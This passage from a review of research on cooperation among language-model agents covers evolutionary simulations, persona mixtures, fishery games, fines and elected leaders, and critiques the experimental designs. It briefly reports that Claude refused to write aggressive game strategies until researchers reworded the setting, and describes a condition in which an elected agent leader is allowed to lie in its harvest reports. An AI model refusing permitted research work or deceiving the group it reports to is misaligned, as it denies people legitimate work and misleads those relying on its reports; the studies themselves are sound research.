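The rewriting, rather than selection, may also change the population, and this problem is harder to rule out. It also affects *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving resources to others. In each generation, the half that earned more survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Cooperation might have changed in the same ways no matter who had advised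 the newcomers.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how large such a drift could be. Their 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for money, which isn't a social dilemma. The agents differed only in their prompts. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When the researchers removed all payments and chose at random which agents to replace and copy, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This second rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise under selection. An experiment without a random-copying control therefore can't attribute its whole result to the copying of successful agents. Suzuki and Arita's control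 doesn't provide this comparison, because its agents were also under selection.

### When aggressive agents start in the majority

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, avoided this problem by copying the attitude exactly. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each attitude. They used three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game, and the "refine" prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asked the model to turn its approach into a strategy for the game. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a situation about academics sharing their findings,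 so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

Each population had 12 players. Each player played 1,000 rounds against every other player, drawing a new strategy that matched its attitude for each match. The simulation then cloned one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the clone replaced a player picked at random. This procedure, called a Moran process, continued until only one attitude was left. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

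The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the aggressive attitude took over. The balanced populations started with four players of each attitude, and the others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model and prompt | Balanced | Aggressive majority | Balanced, with errors | Aggressive majority, with errors |
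|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14 | 66 | 16 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19 | 49 | 28 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13 | 35 | 23 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 | 36 | 15 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16 | 50 | 37 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14 | 41 | 17 | 61 |
| Expected if payoffs made no difference | 33 | 67 | 33 | 67 |

Without errors, aggression was a disadvantage in every case except one, in which aggressive ChatGPT-4o agents with the default prompt started in the majority and did about as well as chance. Against an aggressive opponent, these aggressive agents earned 1.81 points per round and cooperative agents earned 1.55. Against a cooperative opponent, aggressive agents earned 2.09 and cooperative agents earned 3.00. The advantage of being cooperative therefore grew with the number of other cooperative agents. With neutral agents included, an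 aggressive agent in the balanced population averaged about 2.08 points and a cooperative agent 2.47. With eight aggressive agents, both averaged 1.94, so selection favoured neither.

A larger aggressive majority should therefore favour aggression with this model and prompt. The neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones, so two thirds of the agents in the balanced population were in effect cooperative.

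Willis and colleagues warn that asking a model to refine its strategies could be dangerous because it makes the aggressive ones more successful. The results for Claude fit this warning, since its aggressive majorities took over in 50% of runs with refinement and 36% without. But refinement lowered the figure for ChatGPT-4o from 66% to 49%. The refined aggressive strategies also earned more in part because they cooperated more, so calling them aggressive overstates the threat.

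Errors generally helped the aggressive agents, probably because an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from a mistake and has less reason to retaliate.

Newer models follow a similar pattern. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using the same three prompts and 500 runs per condition. From a balanced start without errors, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs. From an aggressive majority, it took over in 12% to 65% of runs without errors and 52% to 77% with errors. In the runs with errors, three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, all with Gemini models, exceeded the 67% expected by chance.

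### Imitation among 512 users

Larger groups produced a much less favourable result. In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each had a model (Claude, Gemini or GPT) and an attitude (Collective or Selfish). The users' agents ran the strategies the models had written for the three group games. Users copied the model and attitude together, so the population mixed models as well as personas.

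In each generation, the simulation formed random groups until everyone had played four games. Each user then looked at one other user and applied the Fermi rule with β at 1. Afterwards, each user's model and attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. A user whose setup changed received a new program from the matching set, since users could learn a peer's model, attitude and payoff but not the program itself. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations of each run:

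| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users dominated all three games. GPT's Selfish strategies alone accounted for 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk dilemma. Efficiency in the collective-risk dilemma was 23%, slightly below the 24% that the group would score if all 64 players defected, so the few remaining contributions were wasted.

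Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results seem to conflict with the success of cooperative strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that the copying rule or the population size might explain the conflict. But neither can explain the difference between the two group sizes here, because both sizes were tested with 512 users and the same rule. The number of players in each game is a more likely cause, since an agent in a group can't withhold cooperation from only the defectors.

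Prosocial personas explain less of the high welfare of small groups in the common-pool game than would be expected from the 56% Collective share. Gemini's strategies made up 84% of the population in these groups, split almost equally between Collective and Selfish, and even its Selfish strategies harvest with restraint in groups of four. Users who copied the most successful setup were therefore adopting Gemini as much as a particular persona.

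### Why small groups can protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective users survived in small groups in the public goods and common-pool games. In group selection, a trait spreads because groups with many carriers do better than other groups, even if carriers do worse than non-carriers within their own group.

In the public goods game, a defector earns exactly one unit more per round than a cooperator in the same group, because it keeps the unit that the cooperator contributes. A player in a group of four gains only half a unit by switching to defection, but a user who compares payoffs with a neighbour sees a one-unit difference. However, each member of an all-cooperator group earns 2 units, twice as much as each member of an all-defector group.

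If half the population is Collective, the chance that a random group of four is entirely Collective is (1/2)^4, or one in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion. Successful all-Collective groups that others can copy therefore form regularly when groups are small but almost never when they are large.

But lucky groups aren't enough by themselves. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the defectors still earn more on average in groups of four, because they profit from the cooperators in mixed groups. Cooperators can come out ahead only if they limit these losses, for example by stopping for good as soon as anyone defects. The table gives the average earnings over 20 rounds in such a population, calculated from the payoffs:

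| Group size | What the cooperators do | A cooperator earns | A constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always cooperate | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| 4 | Cooperate until anyone defects | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| 64 | Always cooperate | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| 64 | Cooperate until anyone defects | 20.0 | 21.0 |

In groups of four, conditional cooperators earn slightly less than the defectors in the same group. They make up for it in the one case in eight where all three partners are also cooperators and everyone earns 40. They have the advantage when they make up more than about 30% of the population, but in groups of 64 they would need to make up about 95%. A few conditional cooperators therefore can't spread at either group size.

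The models' programs are less strict than this. Many Collective programs tolerate some defection, and many Selfish programs cooperate once enough others do, so the 30% and 95% figures are illustrations rather than predictions.

One of Willis and colleagues' own tests fits this explanation. They raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, which averages out the luck of being in a good or bad group. If cooperation depended on users copying a few exceptionally lucky peers, the Collective share should have fallen. In groups of four, it stayed at 40% in the public goods game and went from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game. Collective agents' average earnings, which more games don't change, appear to matter more than occasional outstanding results.

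Group selection helps less in the collective-risk dilemma because an all-Collective group wastes contributions and so isn't the best kind of group. A Selfish user who joins a group with enough contributors earns more without making the group fail, which gives other users a reason to copy them.

### When the whole population is one group

Group selection requires more than one group. Within a single group, a public goods defector always earns one unit more than the cooperators it is compared with, however valuable the public good is. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) shows more generally that, under the Fermi rule, if two actions' payoffs always differ by a fixed amount, changes that preserve this difference don't affect copying. In a single group, raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 would therefore raise everyone's payoff when the group cooperates, but it wouldn't slow the spread of unconditional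 defection.

Huynh and colleagues found that population size can reverse which agents spread. They applied the Fermi rule to five models without personas, using the payoffs from their mixed-model groups of six. In their collective-risk game, an agent that contributes less than another member of its group has a higher expected payoff than that member, unless failure is certain to destroy all savings.

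Suppose the risk of losing everything after a failure is 90%. Five players each contribute their fair share of 20 units, and the sixth contributes nothing. The pool of 100 misses the target of 120, so the sixth player can expect to keep 4 units and the others 2 each. If these six are the whole population, the free-rider is the most successful player and the others tend to copy it, even though all six would have kept 20 units if it had contributed its share.

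If the population instead has 30 members in random groups, most of the fair-sharers don't meet the free-rider in a given game. The fair-sharers average about 17 units, while the free-rider still gets 4. The models showed the same reversal. In a population of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

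Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment on prompts in which selection between individuals led to defection, while selection between groups kept the prompts prosocial. Copying the best agent within a team may therefore give a developer a very different result from copying the best team.

### How much the result depends on the copying rule

Willis and colleagues repeated their simulations with weaker selection (β = 0.25) and stronger selection (β = 4) than in the main runs (β = 1). The table gives the results.

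| Game and group size | Welfare, β = 0.25 | Collective share, β = 0.25 | Welfare, β = 4 | Collective share, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% | 53% | 49% | 18% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67% | 26% | 56% | 24% |
| Common pool, 4 | 83% | 61% | 94% | 12% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19% | 23% | 1% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% | 24% | 24% | 3% |
| Common pool, 64 | 24% | 36% | 8% | 6% |

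Groups of 64 did badly at every setting of β, but the Collective share is much more sensitive to it. In the public goods game with groups of four, the Collective share falls from 53% to 18% as users give more weight to payoffs, and welfare falls with it. In the common-pool game with groups of four, the Collective share drops to 12% but welfare rises to 94%, with Gemini's Selfish strategies making up 87% of the population. The share of users who choose a prosocial instruction is therefore a misleading measure of how well this population is doing.

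Random changes of attitude can keep some Collective users in large groups at low values of β, so their presence isn't evidence of a stable minority of contributors. In a group of 64 defectors, a Collective program that stops contributing after the first round loses only about one unit over the whole public goods game. That is a gap of 0.017 on Willis and colleagues' scale, and with β at 1 it gives a Collective user about a 50.4% chance of copying a Selfish one, so selection against such a program is very weak.

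The simulation also assumes that users can see each other's payoffs, switch freely, and care only about payoffs. A real user might stay with a familiar product, or keep an altruistic assistant on principle. The agents are anonymous and can't communicate, so they can't agree on a norm or avoid a known free-rider. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a guide to where imitation pushes a population, not as a forecast of how quickly a real population would get there.

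Visible payoffs may be the least important of these assumptions, because selection can work without anyone comparing results. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the agents never learned what they were paid for or that they could go bankrupt. When the market charged agents for each token (a short piece of text) they produced but not for mistakes, their answers became shorter and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of the ten runs, every prompt in the final population descended from a single founder.

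## Does a group of varied personas do better than a uniform one?

When agents copy successful peers, the population tends to become uniform, as it did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. That would be a loss if varied groups did better than uniform ones. Many experiments with mixed groups bear on this question, but most change two things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of variety.

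### The average and the spread

A group that is half altruistic and half selfish is more varied than an all-selfish group, but it is also more altruistic on average. If it does better, that may be only because the altruists contributed more. To test the effect of variety, an experimenter has to keep the average fixed and change only how far the agents differ from it. With social value orientation, for example, five agents at 30 degrees could be the control for a group with angles of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees.

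In Willis and colleagues' mixtures, each step from Selfish to Collective changes the group's average as well as its variety. A partial remedy is to compare a half-and-half group's result with the midpoint between the results of the two uniform groups. In the public goods game, agents that ignored each other would land exactly on that midpoint. A group of 64 agents using GPT's two typical programs lands far above it with 32 Collective agents and far below it with 31. Mixing can therefore look very good or very bad depending on which side of a threshold the group falls on.

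Even a reliable gain over the midpoint would leave a question open, since a uniform group of moderate agents might have gained as much.

### A fishery with hidden payoffs

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* compares altruistic, selfish and half-and-half societies of ten villagers who fish a shared lake. The lake holds up to 300 fish. In each round, every villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock. If S fish remain after the harvest, the next round starts with

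S + r × S × (1 − S/300)

The growth rate r is 0.2 for slow regrowth and 0.6 for fast regrowth. The stock grows most when 150 fish remain, adding 15 fish per round with slow regrowth and 45 with fast. Ten villagers can therefore each take 1.5 or 4.5 fish per round, respectively, indefinitely.

The researchers hid the game's formulas from the agents because a model that is given them may just recall a strategy from its training data. The agents learn from their prompt how many fish they must eat each day and that they die if their total payoff becomes negative. The prompt also includes the other villagers' efforts and payoffs. The agents have to work out from experience how much fishing the lake can bear.

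An agent's persona is a single sentence, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Take as much as you can before others do" for a selfish agent. The agent rewrites this sentence after every round, so the persona only sets a starting point. Agents can also punish each other, and at the end of each round they propose and vote on policies for the village. Everyone sees the winning policy in the next round.

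A run ends when the fish stock collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds. A village can therefore fail by fishing too little as well as too much, so altruism helps less than one might expect.

The researchers first ran the fishery 100 times per condition with simple rule-based agents that used no language model. Each agent was defined by numbers for its effort, harvest limit and readiness to punish, and agents copied higher earners using a formula like the Fermi rule. With slow regrowth, altruistic groups lasted longest. With fast regrowth, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, which sometimes caught too little to live on. The researchers explain that a mixed group starts with more varied strategies, so its agents have more to choose from when they copy others.

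That may be right, but the mixed groups also had a different average starting effort. Altruists started between 0.2 and 0.5 and selfish agents between 0.7 and 1, so the average was 0.35 for an altruistic group, 0.85 for a selfish one and 0.60 for a mixed one. In the later runs with language models, the example policies from DeepSeek-R1, whose villages lasted longest with fast regrowth, settled at an effort of 0.6 to 0.65. If effort has the same effect in both versions, the mixed groups started near a good level, and ten agents that all began at 0.6 might have done as well.

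The two types may also have differed in how often they punished. The text describes altruists as punishing more, but the parameter list gives them a punishing probability of at most 10%, compared with at least 40% for selfish agents. If the list is correct, altruistic groups had almost no enforcement, and mixing in selfish agents supplied some.

### Seven models in the same lake

The researchers then repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 32B and two Llama models. They ran each combination of model, composition and regrowth rate ten times, for 420 runs in all. This time mixed societies were not consistently the best, even with fast regrowth.

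The table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor accounts for. The last row gives the variation that the other three don't account for.

| Source of variation | Slow regrowth | Fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Composition | 2% | 2% |
| Composition having different effects in different models | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs of the same condition | 81% | 66% |

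With fast regrowth, the choice of model mattered more than ten times as much as the choice of personas. The conference version of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* reports that DeepSeek-R1's villages lasted significantly longer than those of each of the six other models. DeepSeek-R1's villages often reached the 50-round limit, especially from a selfish start, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually ended near round 30 whatever their personas. Villages of smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, because some altruistic villages starved.

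Composition did have a small, statistically significant effect when regrowth was fast. But the test covers all three compositions together, so the whole effect could come from the difference between altruistic and selfish villages, with mixed villages exactly in between.

The 2% figure for slow regrowth is an average over all seven models, but the effect of composition differed by model. Altruistic villages lasted longer than selfish ones with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The smaller models exhausted the lake early whatever their personas, which makes composition look almost irrelevant in the average.

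The experiment's detection power is also limited because it used only ten runs, compared with 100 in the rule-based simulation. If runs vary equally in both versions, the ten-run average is about a third as precise. The experiment might therefore miss a modest advantage for mixed villages that the rule-based simulation could have picked up.

### Why mixing stopped helping

The researchers attribute this to language-model agents sticking more closely to the norm they start with. A rule-based agent that meets a higher earner can copy all its numbers, so an effort of 0.9 can become 0.4 in a single step. A language-model agent only reads about the others' efforts and payoffs and then rewords its own strategy. A mixed village still contains varied strategies, but the good ones don't spread as easily.

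The study's data on norms can't show whether this is right, because the study measured how closely the villagers in each society agreed with one another at the end of a run, but not how far they had moved from their starting norms.

In the published examples of village policies, GPT-4o's policy falls from full effort at the start to at most 0.9 by round 10, 0.8 by round 20 and 0.6 by round 30, although the researchers describe its targets as essentially unchanged. DeepSeek-R1's policy reaches 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o takes about three times as long to reach that level, and its villages typically ended near round 30.

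A further experiment with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B removed voting, social learning or both. Without social learning, agents could not see and imitate more successful villagers. The averages below cover all compositions and both regrowth rates. The first average is calculated by assuming that the printed overall average of 21.0 gives the four versions equal weight.

| Version | Average rounds survived |
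|---|---|
| Voting and social learning | 23.0 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Variety was supposed to help through social learning, but social learning did little good. On its own it added less than two rounds, and villages that could vote lasted about four rounds longer without it. The researchers suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, who in a fishery are often the ones taking too much. I think this explains the missing advantage better than attachment to a starting norm does, because a mixed village can't benefit from its range of strategies if its members copy the wrong ones.

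Mixed villages don't seem to have done better with voting alone either. Selfish villages that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds on average. The average for all voting-only villages was 27.1, so the altruistic and mixed ones must have averaged about 21.5 together. The mixed villages could have matched the selfish ones only if the altruistic ones had failed within about five rounds.

The vote may even remove variety, since it gives every agent the same policy to follow.

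### Trained agents with mixed orientations

The idea that varied groups might cooperate better is older than language-model agents. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with neural networks that learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and repeats those that bring reward. Their agents had no prompts. Each had a social value orientation built into its reward:

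reward = own points − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average points to the agent's own, and w sets how much the orientation counts. An agent with a target of 75 degrees therefore loses reward if it takes too large or too small a share of the points.

The agents played two games in groups of five, drawn from populations of 30. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, as in Guo and colleagues' version. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back as long as at least one remains in their patch, so eating the last one permanently destroys the patch. In uniform populations, all agents shared a target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In mixed populations, the average target was between 15 and 75 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 6 to 11 degrees.

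The table shows some of the results. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch, total points | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total points | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
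| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Only the two populations at 45 degrees have the same average, so only a comparison between them isolates the effect of variety. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations collected 98 points more than the uniform ones, a difference of about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. In Cleanup, both kinds of population collected almost nothing.

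McKee and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about mixed populations from the median agent's points. Uniform altruists collected a lot in total but shared it very unequally, so their median was low. Each agent wanted the others to have everything, which was impossible for all of them at once, so most agents worked for the group and a few specialised in collecting the apples. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

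However, these figures pool all the mixed populations and all the uniform ones. The mixed populations did best at 75 degrees, where there was no uniform population to compare them with. Their gain over complete altruists may therefore have come from agents being slightly self-interested rather than from differences between agents.

McKee and colleagues also estimated the effects of the average and the spread separately among the mixed populations, which comes closer to a proper test. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the average angle was high (p = 0.03). They found no such effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30). This is weak evidence for variety, though the range of spreads was also narrow.

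Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested a different possible benefit, whether practising with varied partners prepares an agent for partners it has never met. They trained agents with targets from −15 to 75 degrees (up to 90 in one game), then trained a new, selfish agent to do well against them. In each test, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The score below is the average over the tests.

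| Game | Practised with mixed orientations | Practised with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The differences are small, and varied partners clearly didn't help in general. In the mushroom game, some mushrooms feed the eater and others feed the rest of the group. A second training method, which added partners from earlier stages of training, scored higher in this game with selfish partners too (0.85 compared with 0.76).

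Playing with varied partners taught agents to adapt to their partner in stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In stag hunt, two cooperators earn 4 each, a lone cooperator earns nothing, and a defector earns 2 whatever the partner does. The best choice therefore depends on the partner, and an agent that had played with both cooperators and defectors learned to match its partner's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the varied partners either always cooperated or always defected. Defecting was the best response to both, so the new agent learned to defect against everyone.

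This study measured one selfish agent's success, not the welfare of a mixed group. It also changed the partners' average social preference, because the mixed partners in the two-player games averaged 30 degrees and the comparison partners had no social preference.

### Five orientations on Mars

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) put social value orientations into prompts instead. Five agents, all running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, played Port of Mars, a collective-risk game about a settlement on Mars. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 in each of nine rounds. Random events can damage it further, and everybody loses if it reaches zero. Each player has ten units of time per round to spend on repairs or on earning points.

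The five players had angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, and the settlement survived in 81% of games. The competitive player at −15 degrees spent about three units per round on repairs and finished with ten points on average. The altruist at 60 degrees spent about seven units and finished with four points. Settlements failed when the players with high angles invested less than usual, so the group depended on them.

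When Slumbers and colleagues removed the discussion at the start of each round, survival fell to 71%. The variety of personas may have mattered less in these discussions than the set-up suggests, because a single request to the model generated the whole conversation, with all five orientations in the prompt.

Every group in these main experiments was mixed, so the 81% survival rate doesn't show whether varied groups do better than uniform ones. The right control would be five agents at 18 degrees, the average of the five angles. In principle, they could do equally well, because the settlement's health depends on the total amount of repairs. Five agents spending five units each would maintain it as well as a group in which some spend three and others seven, and they would share the points more equally.

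It is less certain that five agents at 18 degrees would spend that much. The prompts explain the four bands of orientation, and 18 degrees falls in the individualist band, so all five agents would have reason to play as individualists. The mixed group, by contrast, included a prosocial agent and an altruist. Groups with the same average angle may therefore differ in average behaviour, so experimenters should measure both the angle and the behaviour.

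Slumbers and colleagues also tried groups with angles from −30 to 60 degrees. These invested less in repairs, earned fewer points and shared them less equally. Including lower angles can change a group's average as well as its spread, so the result isn't evidence against variety either.

### Changing only the spread

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) separates the effect of the agents' average personality from the effect of how much they differ. The study simulates social networks of 100 language-model agents that discuss contested political topics. Each agent has a level between 0 and 1 for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Bin Tareaf draws these levels from a normal distribution, whose mean sets the average personality and whose spread sets how much the agents differ. In one set of conditions,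 only the spread changes.

Even then, keeping the average constant takes care, because no trait can go above 1. With a target average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, discarding values above 1 leaves an average of about 0.77 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. Bin Tareaf therefore reconstructs the trait levels the agents actually had in every run.

Across 991 simulations with six topics and six models, the spread of personalities had larger effects than any other personality setting. Varied groups held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into camps. Agents in uniform groups tended to agree with each other, and these groups became echo chambers. In tasks with a correct answer, groups were more accurate when their agents interacted more with agents who held opposing opinions, though this pattern comes from differences between groups with different mixes of personalities,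 not between runs of the same mix.

The study measures opinions and accuracy, not cooperation, and its results don't carry over to social dilemmas. Suppose two agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. If one says 80 and the other 120, their average is right, but if both say 80, the average is off by 20. Each agent is off by 20 in both cases, so variety helps only because the errors cancel out. In a social dilemma, a generous agent can also make up for a selfish one in the group's total, but the selfish agent profits from the difference, which gives the generous one a reason to stop being generous.

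In a repeated public goods game, a varied group could do worse than a uniform one even if both give the same average amount at first. If ten conditional cooperators each give half their money, none of them sees anyone giving less than they do. If five instead give everything and five give nothing, the first-round total is the same, but the five who gave may cut back after seeing that the others gave nothing.

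### When should variety help?

A varied group can do better than a uniform one when the payoffs require only some members to contribute. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk dilemma, a group does best if exactly half its members cooperate. Four identical agents that each cooperate with a probability of 50% reach this threshold in 69% of rounds, and 64 such agents reach it in 55%. If half the agents always cooperate and half never do, the average rate of cooperation is the same, but the group reaches the threshold every time and wastes no contributions. In groups of four, this raises the expected welfare efficiency from 0.64 to 1. In the linear public goods game, the same change makes no difference to expected welfare, which is 0.5 either way.

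Identical agents could get the same result by taking turns, if they can communicate or remember whose turn it is. Each would then earn an average of 2.5 per round. With fixed types, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 3, so agents that imitate higher earners would start defecting and erode the mixture that serves the group best.

Variety should help for a similar reason when a task has different roles. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean the river while others collect apples. In one mixed population whose angles averaged 75 degrees, McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher angles cleaned more, so differences in orientation can divide the work without any agreement. Copies of one model without personas tend to act alike, so a developer who wants this division of labour may have to assign it. Directly instructing an agent to clean the river would probably be more reliable than giving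 it a persona that makes cleaning more likely.

A group can also benefit if it starts with several strategies and keeps the best one, as the rule-based villagers may have done. The group then needs a way to tell which strategy is best for it as a whole. In a fishery, the agent that catches the most looks successful until the stock runs low, and by then the others may have copied it. Comparing whole villages after many rounds would be more reliable than comparing neighbours after one, but a single village with one lake can't do that.

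## How do punishment, leadership, reputation and memory change what a mixed group achieves?

Villagers who share one lake could change their rules by fining anyone who overfishes, electing a leader, or remembering who took too much. To measure the effect of a rule, an experimenter has to keep the personas constant and change only the rule.

### Fines among eight diners

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) studied punishment in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Choosing the cheap meal counts as cooperation and choosing the expensive one as defection, because the others pay most of the extra cost. Eight agents, all running Meta's Llama 3 70B, played ten rounds in two groups of four.

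Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies from a 1992 mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson:

| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | Always the cheap meal | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Always the cheap meal | Defectors |
| Moralist | Always the cheap meal | Defectors, and anyone who fails to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | The expensive meal until someone punishes it, then always the cheap one | Nobody |

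Punishing costs the punisher a little and its target more. After each round, agents compared payoffs with a randomly chosen other agent and copied its strategy according to the Fermi rule, with β at 1. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes and three settings for the costs, with one run of each:

| Starting mix | Costs not stated | Penalty 3, cost 1 | Penalty 6, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
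| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over by the second round | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

The same mix therefore had very different outcomes depending on the costs. When the prompt didn't state them, the model chose its own, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that it set the penalty too low. Every run included punishment, so the comparison is between vague and explicit penalties.

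The costs also explain why moralists did well. One group started with one agent of each kind. In the first round, its moralist has a reason to punish the reluctant cooperator for defecting, the easy-going cooperator for not punishing the defection, and the cooperator-punisher for not punishing the easy-going cooperator. Each punishment takes 6 units from the target and 1 from the punisher. If the moralist punishes all three once and the cooperator-punisher punishes the reluctant cooperator once, the moralist loses 3 units, the easy-going cooperator 6, the cooperator-punisher 7 and the reluctant cooperator 12. If the reluctant cooperator then compares payoffs with the moralist, the gap of 9 gives it a 99.99% chance of copying the moralist, unless the expensive meal made up for much of its loss. The moralist also comes out ahead of the other two agents, which never ordered an expensive meal.

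A population taken over by reluctant cooperators could still be cooperating fully, because these agents order the cheap meal for good once someone has punished them. The published charts show the share of each strategy but not what the agents ordered. None of the mixes included an agent that would pay a fine and keep defecting, which is the kind of agent a system of fines most needs to handle.

Each condition had only eight agents and one run, so the results can't establish much. If payoffs had no influence on copying, moralists and cooperator-punishers would displace the others in at most 62.5% of runs from the first mix and 50% from the second, which are their combined starting shares. The chance that they would do so in all four runs with stated costs, and that reluctant cooperators would take over in both other runs, would then be below 1%. So the stated costs probably mattered, but the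 runs can't show how large a penalty has to be or whether moralists do better than cooperator-punishers. When only these two kinds are left, there is nobody to punish and both earn the same, so chance decides between them.

The agents also followed their instructions almost perfectly, always ordering the meal their strategy called for. A short program with the same four strategies would have produced much the same result. The experiment shows that Llama can carry out a punishing strategy, but not that an agent would pay to punish anyone without being told to.

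### Electing someone to set the limit

A group can also coordinate without fines if it agrees on how much each member should take. In Faulkner and colleagues' version of the GovSim fishery, four agents are candidates with their own social value orientations and the rest are neutral voters. Each month, every candidate proposes a policy for the lake without revealing its orientation, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. The winning policy appears in every agent's prompt. The leader sees how much each agent caught, reports on the harvest and opens the discussion. It can't limit catches or impose fines, and in half of the runs the prompt allows it to lie in its report.

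When voters chose among one candidate from each orientation, they gave most of their votes to prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave none to competitive ones. GPT-4.1 voters preferred prosocial candidates in the early months and became more supportive of altruists later. Gemini 2.5 Flash voters sometimes supported individualists, particularly when agents could deceive each other.

The table compares leaderless groups with groups that held elections, averaged over three slates of candidates. The longest possible survival is six months.

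| Model, group size and prompt | Months survived, no leader | Months survived, elected | Total catch, no leader | Total catch, elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, truthful | 1.9 | 4.5 | 118 | 179 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 1.9 | 4.1 | 118 | 168 |
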